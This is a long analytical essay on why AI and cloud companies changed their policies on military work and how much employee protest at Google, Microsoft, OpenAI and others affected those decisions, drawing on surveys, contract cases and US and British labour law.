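Secrecy is probably the main obstacle to staff opposition at the cloud companies and the newcomers, because it is hard for employees to organise against terms they haven't seen. An Oracle or Nvidia employee who read the Pentagon's announcement learned little except that the work would be lawful.

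Timing could also explain some of the silence at Meta. Clegg announced the exemption when partners were already using Llama, so employees had no public negotiation to influence. Google still had to decide whether to renew its Maven contract, whereas Meta's staff would have had to persuade the company to withdraw a model that contractors had already downloaded.

Some employees may have objected only in private, and others may support the work. Some staff at OpenAI and Google defended military contracts against colleagues' criticism, and a company where most employees shared that view would have little protest to report.

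Staff at Microsoft and Amazon had campaigned for years against their companies' contracts with Israel, so neither company belongs among those with little recorded staff opposition. However, there was no well-known protest at either over the May agreements.

Press coverage is a poor guide to what staff thought. When the New York Times and Finley and O'Brien for the Associated Press reported on the eight agreements, they did not mention the letter that Google employees had sent their chief executive four days earlier. A smaller protest at Oracle, Nvidia or Reflection could easily have gone unreported.

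## The reasons companies give for changing their policies

Companies have defended military work in much the same terms whether their staff were vocal or quiet. The table lists five arguments that the companies and their supporters in government have used repeatedly.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies must lead | Authoritarian states are building military AI; democracies will be less safe if they fall behind; private companies make the best AI | Companies in democracies should supply their armed forces |
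| Elected governments decide | Voters can remove a government but not a supplier; existing law already limits military use well enough | Suppliers should allow every lawful use |
| A seat at the table | A supplier can win limits and watch over its product; a company that refuses can do neither | A careful company should sign |
| Blanket bans are too broad | A ban on military work also blocks defensive and humanitarian work; a narrower rule would still prevent the harm | Companies should replace the ban with a narrower rule |
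| A rival will do it | The military will get the technology anyway; the replacement supplier will be less careful | Refusing prevents nothing and may make things worse |

### Democratic leadership

Google gave this reason in 2025 when it dropped its pledge on weapons, and OpenAI and Meta have used versions of it. Amodei believes it too. In his February statement, he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He still refused the "any lawful use" clause. The two positions are consistent because a company's duty to help defend a democracy does not determine the terms on which it should help.

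One objection is that the competition itself is dangerous. Ten days after Google revised its principles, Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025). If he is right, companies that arm their own side may leave everyone less safe. But he also said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. One company's restraint does not bind China, so without an agreement it puts the company's own country at a disadvantage.

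The Council on Foreign Relations objected on different grounds, arguing that the United States hopes to lead in AI through its private sector and so needs people to trust that its companies are free from government influence. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its own position by helping to argue that advanced AI is powerful enough to need non-proliferation controls. The government then argued that something so powerful could not be left to a private company.

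Even people who accept that democracies must lead can disagree about how much a particular limit would hamper the armed forces. The Internet Governance Project (2026) cited AI systems in Ukraine that find and strike targets, with engagement rates three to four times higher than without them. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in such weapons, and that the Pentagon was not planning to use them that way. So even if autonomous drones are very valuable, Anthropic's restriction may have hampered the military very little.

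### Elected governments and lawful use

Emil Michael told reporters in February that letting one company add its own policies to existing law is "not democratic" (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*). He said the Pentagon wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) said private industry had supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without a veto over their military use.

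In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) compared Anthropic's position to Lockheed Martin selling the Pentagon an F-35 and then choosing its missions. He argued that if a new president took office in 2029 and xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, that president should be free to drop xAI. He also argued that people who like Anthropic's limits might not like another company's.

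Some scholars see company limits themselves as a military risk. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what an army is able to decide, and that earlier research gave this little explicit attention. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, notes that the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production, but has no such control over frontier AI.

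The main objection is that the government decides what is lawful, often in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of President George W. Bush's lawyers, who claimed he had inherent power to authorise mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. It later came under statute and court supervision, and Congress ended it only in 2015. A supplier that had agreed to allow every lawful use would have struggled to object before then.

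The public also cannot always rely on other checks on surveillance. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security. An intelligence agency that has just failed to prevent an attack also has strong reasons to collect more data, whatever its internal watchdogs think. Berger therefore wanted technology companies to refuse to take part in abusive surveillance.

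The best reply is that weak laws call for better laws, not for executives to fill the gaps. Many critics of military AI agree. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that using AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Berger worried that companies might also shut down lawful and justified programmes.

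But Congress has not yet written those laws. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the gaps in governing military AI predate the Trump administration and will outlast the dispute with Anthropic. The argument for deferring to government therefore depends on whether existing law is good enough. It is easier to argue that it is for autonomous weapons, on which the Pentagon has a detailed directive, than for the bulk analysis of data that agencies buy.

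The argument is also stronger against a company that interferes during an operation than against one that states its limits before signing, because the government can reject those limits and buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein thought this mostly resolved the conflict in principle, since neither side "gets to conscript the other".

### A seat at the table

OpenAI relied heavily on this argument in February 2026, and Hassabis has also defended taking part in difficult decisions. Suppliers have won some restrictions of varying strength. Anthropic won two binding ones, which the Pentagon later insisted on removing, while Google's reported terms use an unenforceable "should not".

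The companies also gained access to officials. The Intercept reported that, under the 2025 prototype contracts, all four suppliers were to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. OpenAI said the Pentagon also planned a working group with leaders from AI laboratories and cloud companies. No company seems to have named a restraint that resulted from this access.

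OpenAI's March amendment, which restricted surveillance of Americans, is the clearest gain. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes it to public backlash, including the employees' open letter and a boycott by users. Having a contract made the amendment possible, but OpenAI asked for the stricter wording only after people outside the negotiations complained.

Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law, also doubted that contract limits could stop misuse in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money later. The agreements that AI companies reportedly sign fall outside those rules, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It might be able to end the contract, but by then the misuse would have happened. In wartime, even ending the contract might not work. Tillipman cited a Washington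 Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

The best reply is that a supplier can use technology to block a request as it happens. Tillipman accepted that OpenAI's safeguards might be its most meaningful protection, but she asked which part of the agreement would prevail if they blocked a lawful request. Altman told staff he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". In that case, the safeguards would depend partly on OpenAI's models remaining better than those of less demanding rivals.

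So the weak premise is that a supplier can monitor how its product is used and act on what it finds. No one has publicly reported a supplier stopping a prohibited use on a classified network. Such a case could be secret, but Microsoft's experience gives little reason to expect one. It restrained a military customer only after journalists told it what the customer was doing on its ordinary cloud.

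### Bans that also block harmless work

OpenAI used this argument in 2024, when its ban on military work left it unclear whether a project to secure open-source software was allowed. Google made a related point about its 2026 agreement, listing logistics, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure among its government work, according to the Washington Examiner. Michael gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base, and asked "who could oppose" that, SecurityWeek reported.

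A blanket ban blocks some useful work, but companies often replace it with a rule that no longer prevents the harm the ban was meant to prevent. Google could have done the work on its 2026 list without deleting its ban on weapons. Meta exempted its military partners without publishing any firm limit on weapons or surveillance.

A rule that allows only "defensive" work also has problems. Shoker advised readers to pay attention when companies say their technology has no "offensive" use. In an autonomous weapon, the trigger may be the part that involves the least AI, so a company can supply much of what makes the weapon autonomous and still say its technology does not fire the weapon. OpenAI dropped the distinction between offence and defence in its July principles.

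A company can instead name particular uses. Anthropic tried this, and critics still objected. An article in Small Wars Journal called the company's ethics inconsistent because it had agreed in December 2025 to allow missile and cyber defence while insisting on limits it had written itself. The Internet Governance Project found its term "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise. The charge of inconsistency is weak, since a company can reasonably permit one military use and forbid another. The complaint about precision matters more, because soldiers need to know in advance what they may do.

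A company could write a more precise rule that allows for weapons like Michael's laser. It could copy the exemption for supervised base defences from the Pentagon's own directive and keep its ban on other autonomous weapons.

### A less careful rival

Rozenshtein predicted in February that the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else" if Anthropic held firm. Altman made the same argument to OpenAI's staff, suggesting that xAI would do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

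Rivals usually did step in. Another contractor took over Google's share of Maven, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive from Microsoft towards Amazon. xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on one supplier was a priority (Tom's Hardware), which makes a single company's refusal even less effective.

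A company's refusal can cause delay and expense even when it does not stop the work, because replacing a supplier takes time. Zvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* in March that Claude was still the only model in use on classified networks, because OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. The Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In the Israeli case, Israel Hayom (2025) reported that analysts expected the move to another cloud to take time and effort without paralysing Unit 8200, though the unit's analysis might become less efficient for a while.

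The replacement is not always less careful. OpenAI's written terms are weaker than Anthropic's red lines, but its technical controls may make those terms easier to enforce.

The strongest objection is that companies make the prediction that rivals will step in come true by acting on it. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged them to refuse together, arguing that they have leverage because only a few companies make frontier models. It also warned that a supplier can share the blame for harm it made possible, as Facebook did after the violence in Myanmar. But xAI had reportedly signed before the article's final version appeared, so the refusal would not have included every company. It might still have helped if the Pentagon considered Grok a poor substitute for the other models. The argument from rivals is therefore strongest when a comparable product is immediately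 available, which was not the case in February 2026.

### Reasons companies seldom state

Companies rarely say publicly that they want the money. The best direct evidence that they do is still the leaked Google emails of 2017, in which sales staff hoped Maven would lead to much larger contracts. Just Security noted that defence contracts tend to be large and stable. But companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of revenue. Anthropic risked its contract over two restrictions, and had earlier turned away Chinese-linked customers who were apparently worth more.

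Fear of retaliation may now motivate companies more than revenue does. Anthropic told a court that the government's penalties could cost it many times the value of its Pentagon contract. Rozenshtein noted that, before the penalties, a senior official had told Axios the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". After the appeals court upheld one of the designations, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warned of more uncertainty for contractors. The pressure could also spread beyond defence. Tillipman reported that the General Services Administration, which oversees much civilian purchasing, had proposed barring AI systems from refusing government work because of their suppliers' policies.

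No executive at OpenAI or Google has publicly said that fear made the company sign. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic, and a badly frightened company might have avoided doing that. Fear is a more plausible motive at Google, which signed after seeing the penalties, but nothing shows how much fear mattered.

The evidence that companies change their policies to win government goodwill is mostly circumstantial. For example, Google revised its policy in 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Just Security listed political goodwill among the benefits of defence work but did not show that any company had signed a contract to get it. The 2017 emails are again more direct evidence, because they show how much Google's sales team valued the Pentagon's help with the company's security certification.

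Research does little to separate these motives from the stated ones. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little evidence beyond individual cases of how far ethical concerns keep AI companies away from defence work. It noted that some firms cite their employees' or investors' concerns when they decline to compete. Google's withdrawal from bidding for the JEDI cloud contract in 2018 showed that a company giving this reason may also doubt that it would win.

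## What staff pressure changed and what it did not

Employees clearly helped end a military contract once, at Google in 2018. They probably also contributed to Microsoft's cut in services to Unit 8200 in 2025 and to OpenAI's contract amendment in March 2026, though journalists and customers account for much of both changes. In the other cases, companies either kept to their plans or changed them for reasons that had little to do with their staff.

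The table applies the five tests to each case. "None visible" means no public evidence links a change to employees, who may still have influenced it in private.

| Case | Did the text or contract change? | Who credited staff? | Another sufficient cause? | Did it last? | Substitution? | Effect of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Yes, both | Google's cloud chief, who blamed the "backlash" | None known | Weapons ban lasted under seven years | Yes, within nine months | Contract dropped, text changed |
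| Google, JEDI bid, 2018 | No bid made | Nobody directly; Google cited its principles | Yes, missing certifications | Until 2021 | Yes, Microsoft won it | Possible added cost |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | No | Nobody | – | – | – | None visible |
| Google, Nimbus and the DeepMind letter, 2021–24 | No | Nobody | – | – | Amazon was available | None visible |
| OpenAI, Anduril, 2024 | No | Nobody | – | – | – | None visible |
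| Google, pledge removed, 2025 | Yes, against staff wishes | Nobody | Yes, competition and the market for government work | Still in force | – | Possible earlier delay |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Services cut under an existing rule | Microsoft, for its first review only | Yes, press evidence and perhaps European law | So far | Reportedly | Contract partly dropped |
| Anthropic, refusal, 2026 | Two limits kept | Nobody | Yes, its leaders' convictions | So far | Yes, after months of work | None visible |
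| OpenAI, amendment, 2026 | Yes | Nobody directly; Altman cited the attention to the issue | Yes, public criticism | So far | xAI was available | Text changed, staff share unclear |
| Google, classified agreement, 2026 | No known concession | A former official, for added worries | – | A few weeks | Others had signed | At most a delay |
| Meta, xAI and Mistral | Meta's terms loosened | No known protest | – | – | – | None visible |

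### Contracts dropped, texts changed and work delayed

Google and Microsoft both stopped work fairly easily. Google let a contract expire and Microsoft enforced an existing rule, so neither had to persuade the customer to accept a new rule.

Nimbus was harder for Google to leave than Maven. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues compared 43 disputes over AI systems, including these two. They write that Google's contract with Israel prevents the company from withdrawing its services. They also think the Nimbus protest failed partly because the harms were anticipated, not immediate, which made it harder to say who was responsible. The difference between the contracts is the better explanation, because the harms that Google's staff feared from Maven were mostly in the future too.

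Pi and colleagues drew their cases from an incident database, earlier studies and the press, and three researchers coded them. The team chose cases for variety and good documentation, so the sample can suggest why protests fail but cannot show how often they do.

Staff can find it easier to win a change of text than the end of a contract, but how long the change lasts depends on whether the text is in the company's own policy or in a contract. Google could delete its 2018 ban on weapons by itself, and eventually did. OpenAI needs the Pentagon's agreement to rewrite its March amendment, so the new limits on surveillance should be harder to remove than a published principle, though they could restrict less than they appear to.

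Delays are the hardest effects to establish. The engineers who declined to build Google's "air gap" in 2018 may have made it harder for the company to compete for classified work. The 2026 court brief may have slowed Google's talks with the Pentagon, but negotiations over classified contracts can take several weeks even without a protest.

One failed appeal received little attention. On 27 February 2026 a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published a letter asking those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Bloomberg reported that the request also covered contracts signed by "the frontier labs they invest in". This addition was shrewd, because Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. By 1 May all three companies had their own agreements for classified networks.

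The share of staff who signed does not predict these results well. About 5 per cent of Google's employees signed the Maven letter and won much of what they wanted, while about 5 per cent of DeepMind's signed the 2024 letter and won no known concessions. The Maven signatories opposed a contract that was coming up for renewal, whereas the DeepMind employees were asking Google to restrict a business it was trying to expand.

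### Google in 2018 and 2026, in numbers

Google is the closest case to a repeated experiment, because its employees petitioned the same chief executive about Pentagon work twice, eight years apart. The percentages below are shares of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and nearly 200,000 in 2026.

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
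|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the letter to Pichai | Over 4,000 by June | Over 600 on 27 April; about 1,000 by early May |
| Share of workforce | 4.7% | 0.3%, then 0.5% |
| Known resignations over the work | About 12, before Google's decision | 2 over the agreement alone, 4 including people with wider objections, all after it |
| Resignations per employee | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000 |
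| Value to Google | $15 million over 18 months, by its sales team's estimate | Amended a contract worth up to $200 million; the value of the classified part is unpublished |
| Time between the letter and the outcome | About two months | About a day |
| Job market | AI specialists scarce, salaries rising | Layoffs across the industry; fierce bidding for a few top researchers |

The share of employees who signed fell by a factor of about nine, because the number of signatures fell to a quarter while the workforce more than doubled. The April letter would have needed about 9,400 signatures to match the 2018 share.

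These figures are approximate. Sources put the Maven total between 3,000 and 5,000, mostly because they counted at different times. The 2026 figure of 1,000 comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher, while Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gives more than 580. With the least favourable combination of these numbers, participation in 2026 was still only about a seventh of its 2018 level.

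Alphabet's total workforce may also be the wrong denominator, because much of its growth since 2018 was outside DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Alex Turner's February petition to Jeff Dean gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. If all of them came from DeepMind, and it still had roughly the 4,000 people implied by the 2024 letter, about 6 per cent of its staff signed. Concern may therefore have been as common at DeepMind as it was across Google in 2018.

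The smaller turnout probably did not decide the outcome, since 9,400 signatures would have arrived just as late. In 2018, by contrast, employees learned of the contract in February, more than a year before it was due to end.

### Explanations for the weaker result

Fewer employees signed in the 2026 campaign, and Google's leaders were less willing to give way. Accounts of the campaign often treat these as one change, but each needs its own explanation.

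Google dismissed about 50 people over the Nimbus protests in April 2024, according to the organisers. The DeepMind letter still appeared a month later, with nearly 200 names. Signing a letter is much safer than occupying an office, so the dismissals may have discouraged disruptive protest more than petitions.

A harder labour market could also keep people quiet. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for employees' loss of influence. But a weak job market need not prevent a larger protest. A database of worker protests records 290 signatures on Microsoft's 2019 headset letter, or about 0.2 per cent of a workforce of over 130,000. In 2025, in a much worse market, 1,527 Microsoft employees signed the petition over Gaza, about 0.7 per cent of roughly 228,000. The comparison doesn't show that layoffs have no effect on protest, because the war in Gaza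 probably mattered more to many employees than an Army headset did, and that campaign ran for longer.

Google had also closed many of the mailing lists where the 2018 protest began, and some employees in 2026 did not know that the April letter existed. The signature counts therefore don't show whether employees who didn't sign were unaware of the letter, afraid for their jobs, or indifferent.

More money is a weak explanation for the leaders' decision. The 2025 contract's ceiling of $200 million was about 13 times the sales team's estimate for Maven, but that is still small for Alphabet. Google's executives also gave up Maven in 2018 even though they saw it as a step towards JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion.

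Government threats had more obvious force. By April 2026, Google had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from defense contractors. Nolan wrote in May that Google could argue that refusing the clause carried significant legal and business risks, an argument it could not have made about leaving Maven. But Google had become less responsive to staff before those threats. It met none of the DeepMind letter's demands in 2024 and deleted its pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon penalised anyone.

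Amazon had been willing to do the Maven work in 2018, but by April 2026 two of Google's competitors, OpenAI and xAI, had publicly accepted nearly the same clause. Google could therefore sign without standing out. OpenAI announced its agreement on the day the government announced its penalties against Anthropic, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether the threat or the competitors influenced Google more.

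The evidence therefore rules out government threats as the original reason Google stopped listening, and makes the size of the contract an unlikely reason. It does not show how much of the fall in signatures came from fear, layoffs or poor communication.

### Whether opinion changed after Ukraine

Nobody seems to have published the same survey of engineers from before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The existing surveys differ in both their questions and their respondents, so they can't be used to test the common claim that the invasion made engineers more willing to work for the armed forces.

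*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI specialists for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared the results with a larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) asked computer science students about their job searches.

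| | CSET | RAND | Abdalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March to May 2020 | 2021 | Published in 2026 |
| People asked | AI specialists at companies in six US cities | Software engineers at large technology firms and defence contractors, and graduates of leading universities | Computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the US |
| Responses | 160, or 4% of those asked | 1,178, or 1.1% | 129, with results mainly from 90 near or just past graduation |
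| Main finding | 38% positive about Pentagon AI projects, nearly 40% neutral, under a quarter negative | Most comfortable with many military uses; 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force | 48% unconcerned about military use of their work, 30% concerned |

Most specialists were already neutral or positive about military work in 2020, two years after Maven and two years before the invasion. So the Maven protesters were probably a committed minority from the start, as Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit said, and they could have lost later even if the average engineer's view hadn't changed.

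All three surveys have serious limits. Very few of the professionals replied, and those who did may have had unusual views. CSET later gave slightly different figures for its own survey, reporting 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 per cent. The student sample is small and mostly Canadian, and it includes people who had not yet worked in the industry.

The CSET survey also included an experiment that resembles the Microsoft dispute. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts and asked whether they would work on it. Of those offered a project to help American soldiers in battle by using augmented-reality headsets, 42 per cent were willing, compared with 86 per cent of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States. Each group had only about 20 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but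 the difference between battlefield and humanitarian work was statistically significant.

Respondents who disliked a contract mostly said they would avoid the project or tell a superior. Very few said they would resign, protest publicly or speak out under their own names. Many employees can therefore object to a contract with almost no protest, especially at a company large enough to assign willing people to the work. Assigning willing people helps less with a general-purpose model, because nearly everyone who improves the model contributes to its military use.

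The student survey found another obstacle to organising. Thirty per cent of respondents were concerned about military use of their work, but they guessed that only 17 per cent of people in their field were. If employees underestimate their colleagues' concern in the same way, many will keep quiet because they think they are almost alone. The February 2026 letter was meant to correct this by showing staff at Google and OpenAI how many others agreed with them.

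The 2018 letter opposed all "warfare technology" and gathered several times as many Google signatures as the February 2026 letter, which asked for two specific limits. The surveys suggest that narrow demands should attract more support than broad ones. RAND's respondents accepted much military AI but strongly disliked weapons that kill without supervision, an objection close to one of Anthropic's red lines, so people who agree with a demand evidently do not always sign a letter that makes it.

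### Where employees get their leverage

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the Cambridge researcher Belfield reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and tried to explain why protest had worked at companies such as Google. Belfield concluded that the campaigns succeeded mainly because AI specialists were scarce, and therefore hard to replace, and because they shared a culture that helped them act together. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, in 2019, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

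Belfield warned that both advantages might weaken as universities trained more people and newcomers from outside the small AI conference community entered the field. The paper offers a history and a theory rather than a statistical test, and it appeared before Google dropped its pledge. But Belfield's warning about the supply of trained people was partly right.

By 2026 the job market had split. Several students told Abdalla and colleagues that they could not be choosy about jobs, and on average the students ranked ethical concerns below pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture and professional development. Meanwhile Google was paying large retention bonuses to some DeepMind staff. Nolan reported that in one week in June it lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Hassabis's advice still applied to people like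 these, but much less to ordinary engineers.

Turner had similarly concluded that one threat from Dean might achieve more than 100 ordinary resignations would. But the few people with this power have to agree to use it. DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures had several overlapping causes, including rivals' offers, the chance to own shares before a company went public, and frustration at falling behind. No one has reported a senior researcher winning a limit on military use by threatening to leave.

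Belfield also thought employees had more power at companies that sell to the public. Google depends on consumers' goodwill, whereas Palantir depends on a few large clients. This view fits OpenAI's amendment, which followed a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Claude. It fits Google in 2026 less well, but consumer pressure works only if consumers are paying attention, and no comparable boycott seems to have followed Google's agreement.

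An appendix to the paper treated employees, executives and government as three "veto players", any of whom could stop leading AI companies from working on autonomous weapons. But the later cases show that even if employees can veto their own company's work, the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to agree. To stop the work altogether, employees would have to win at every such company.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied a wider range of protests. They selected 25 actions that involved AI and took place between 2010 and 2020 from an archive of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry. Ten of the 25 opposed particular corporate contracts. They built the archive mainly from English-language news, so it favours large American companies and protests that reporters noticed. It is better evidence of how employees organise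 than of how often they succeed.

One study found that workers justify their demands on three grounds: that a system harms them, that they should have a say in how others use what they make, and that they know the system's dangers better than managers do. The Maven and headset letters relied on the second ground. The 2026 court brief relied more on expertise, since its signatories told the court that Anthropic's worries about AI were technically reasonable. Workers who protest military use can seldom claim that the system harms them, the claim American labour law protects best.

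Interviews also suggest that staff have weak formal powers. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 American technology workers who had taken part in organising, and describes a workforce "lacking levers for ethical accountability". The study did not interview workers who had not organised, so it cannot show what they wanted.

### Legal protection in the United States and Britain

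Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment protects them from the government but not from a private employer. Their main protection is the National Labor Relations Act, which covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors.

The Act plainly covers a group letter about layoffs or unsafe offices. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court said the Act can also cover appeals on wider political questions, but not when their connection with employees' own interests is too weak. The connection may be too weak in a letter asking a company not to sell software to an army. The labour board attorney who reviewed Microsoft's dismissals over Gaza took this view.

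Employees can strengthen their case by showing how the customer affects their own work. They could object, for example, that the company moved them to a weapons project without telling them, or that a military contract puts them in danger. But they can still lose legal protection because of how they protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer could dismiss workers who had occupied its factory. In 1953 it upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had attacked their station's programmes in a leaflet that didn't mention their dispute over working conditions. The employees who held a sit-in at Google also occupied their employer's property, and an employee who publicly condemns a product as dangerous risks losing protection as the technicians did.

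Whistleblower laws cover a different kind of complaint. A federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about certain wrongdoing, such as a breach of law related to a contract. It does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

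These laws therefore offer little protection to someone who thinks a use is legal but wrong. That is the central complaint about "any lawful use" clauses, and especially about the bulk analysis of purchased data. California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, but it is uncertain how far this would protect an internal campaign against one of the company's customers.

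British employees have somewhat more protection. They can challenge an unfair dismissal after two years in a job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. From their first day, they are protected if they report information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, as long as they also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. The wrongdoing can take place abroad, so a DeepMind employee in London with evidence that a foreign army was using Google's technology unlawfully might be protected. Believing only that a contract is immoral would not be enough. Stricter conditions apply to talking to the press, and the protection does not cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as one that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

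The Equality Act also protects serious philosophical beliefs, which may include pacifism, so it could help an engineer whose managers punish them for opposing war. An employer can still discipline someone for expressing a belief in an objectionable way, if its response is proportionate. The Act also gives employees no general right to choose the company's customers.

Unions face a similar limit. British law protects strikes over disputes that relate wholly or mainly to matters such as pay and working conditions, so it probably would not protect a strike called only because Google sells to the Pentagon. The DeepMind organisers' proposal for a right to refuse certain work is a clever way round this, because it would make the dispute about terms of employment instead of customers.

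Nolan reported that Google offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, instead of recognising the union, and that the two sides disagreed over which staff the union should represent. In August Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and an executive in California took over day-to-day control. Some employees worried that American managers would be less willing to negotiate. Google denied that power was shifting away from London.

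### Effects that are hard to see

A company that expects its staff to protest may decide not to bid, which leaves outsiders no contract or protest to count. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* noted that the evidence on this rarely goes beyond individual cases.

The available data do not suggest that many companies avoided military work. Aiken and colleagues cite an analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 that found no general split between Silicon Valley and Washington. Of the 62 companies where their own respondents worked, 47 per cent had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Staff pressure could still have kept a few important companies out of particular projects, but this would barely show up in industry-wide figures.

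Lost recruits are also difficult to count. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Some specialists in the CSET survey said concerns about working with the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work. But among the students who had ethical concerns and had applied to a company connected with those concerns, only 55 per cent said that learning more would make them less likely to apply. Their concerns covered privacy and working conditions as well as military use.

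A company with thousands of applicants can replace a graduate who withdraws, but it may struggle to replace a researcher who leads a major project. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's clause attracted the people who moved there from DeepMind in 2026. The employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons, such as money and burnout.

Maven's most lasting effect may be officials' distrust. Belfield judged in 2020 that employees had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the American military and technology companies. Pentagon officials were still citing Google's withdrawal in 2026, eight years later.

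Distrust can weaken the employees who caused it, because it also gives officials a reason to hire several companies so that none is essential. The Pentagon did this in 2026, though Maven was at most a contributing cause. Each additional supplier reduces what the staff of any one company can achieve by persuading it to leave.
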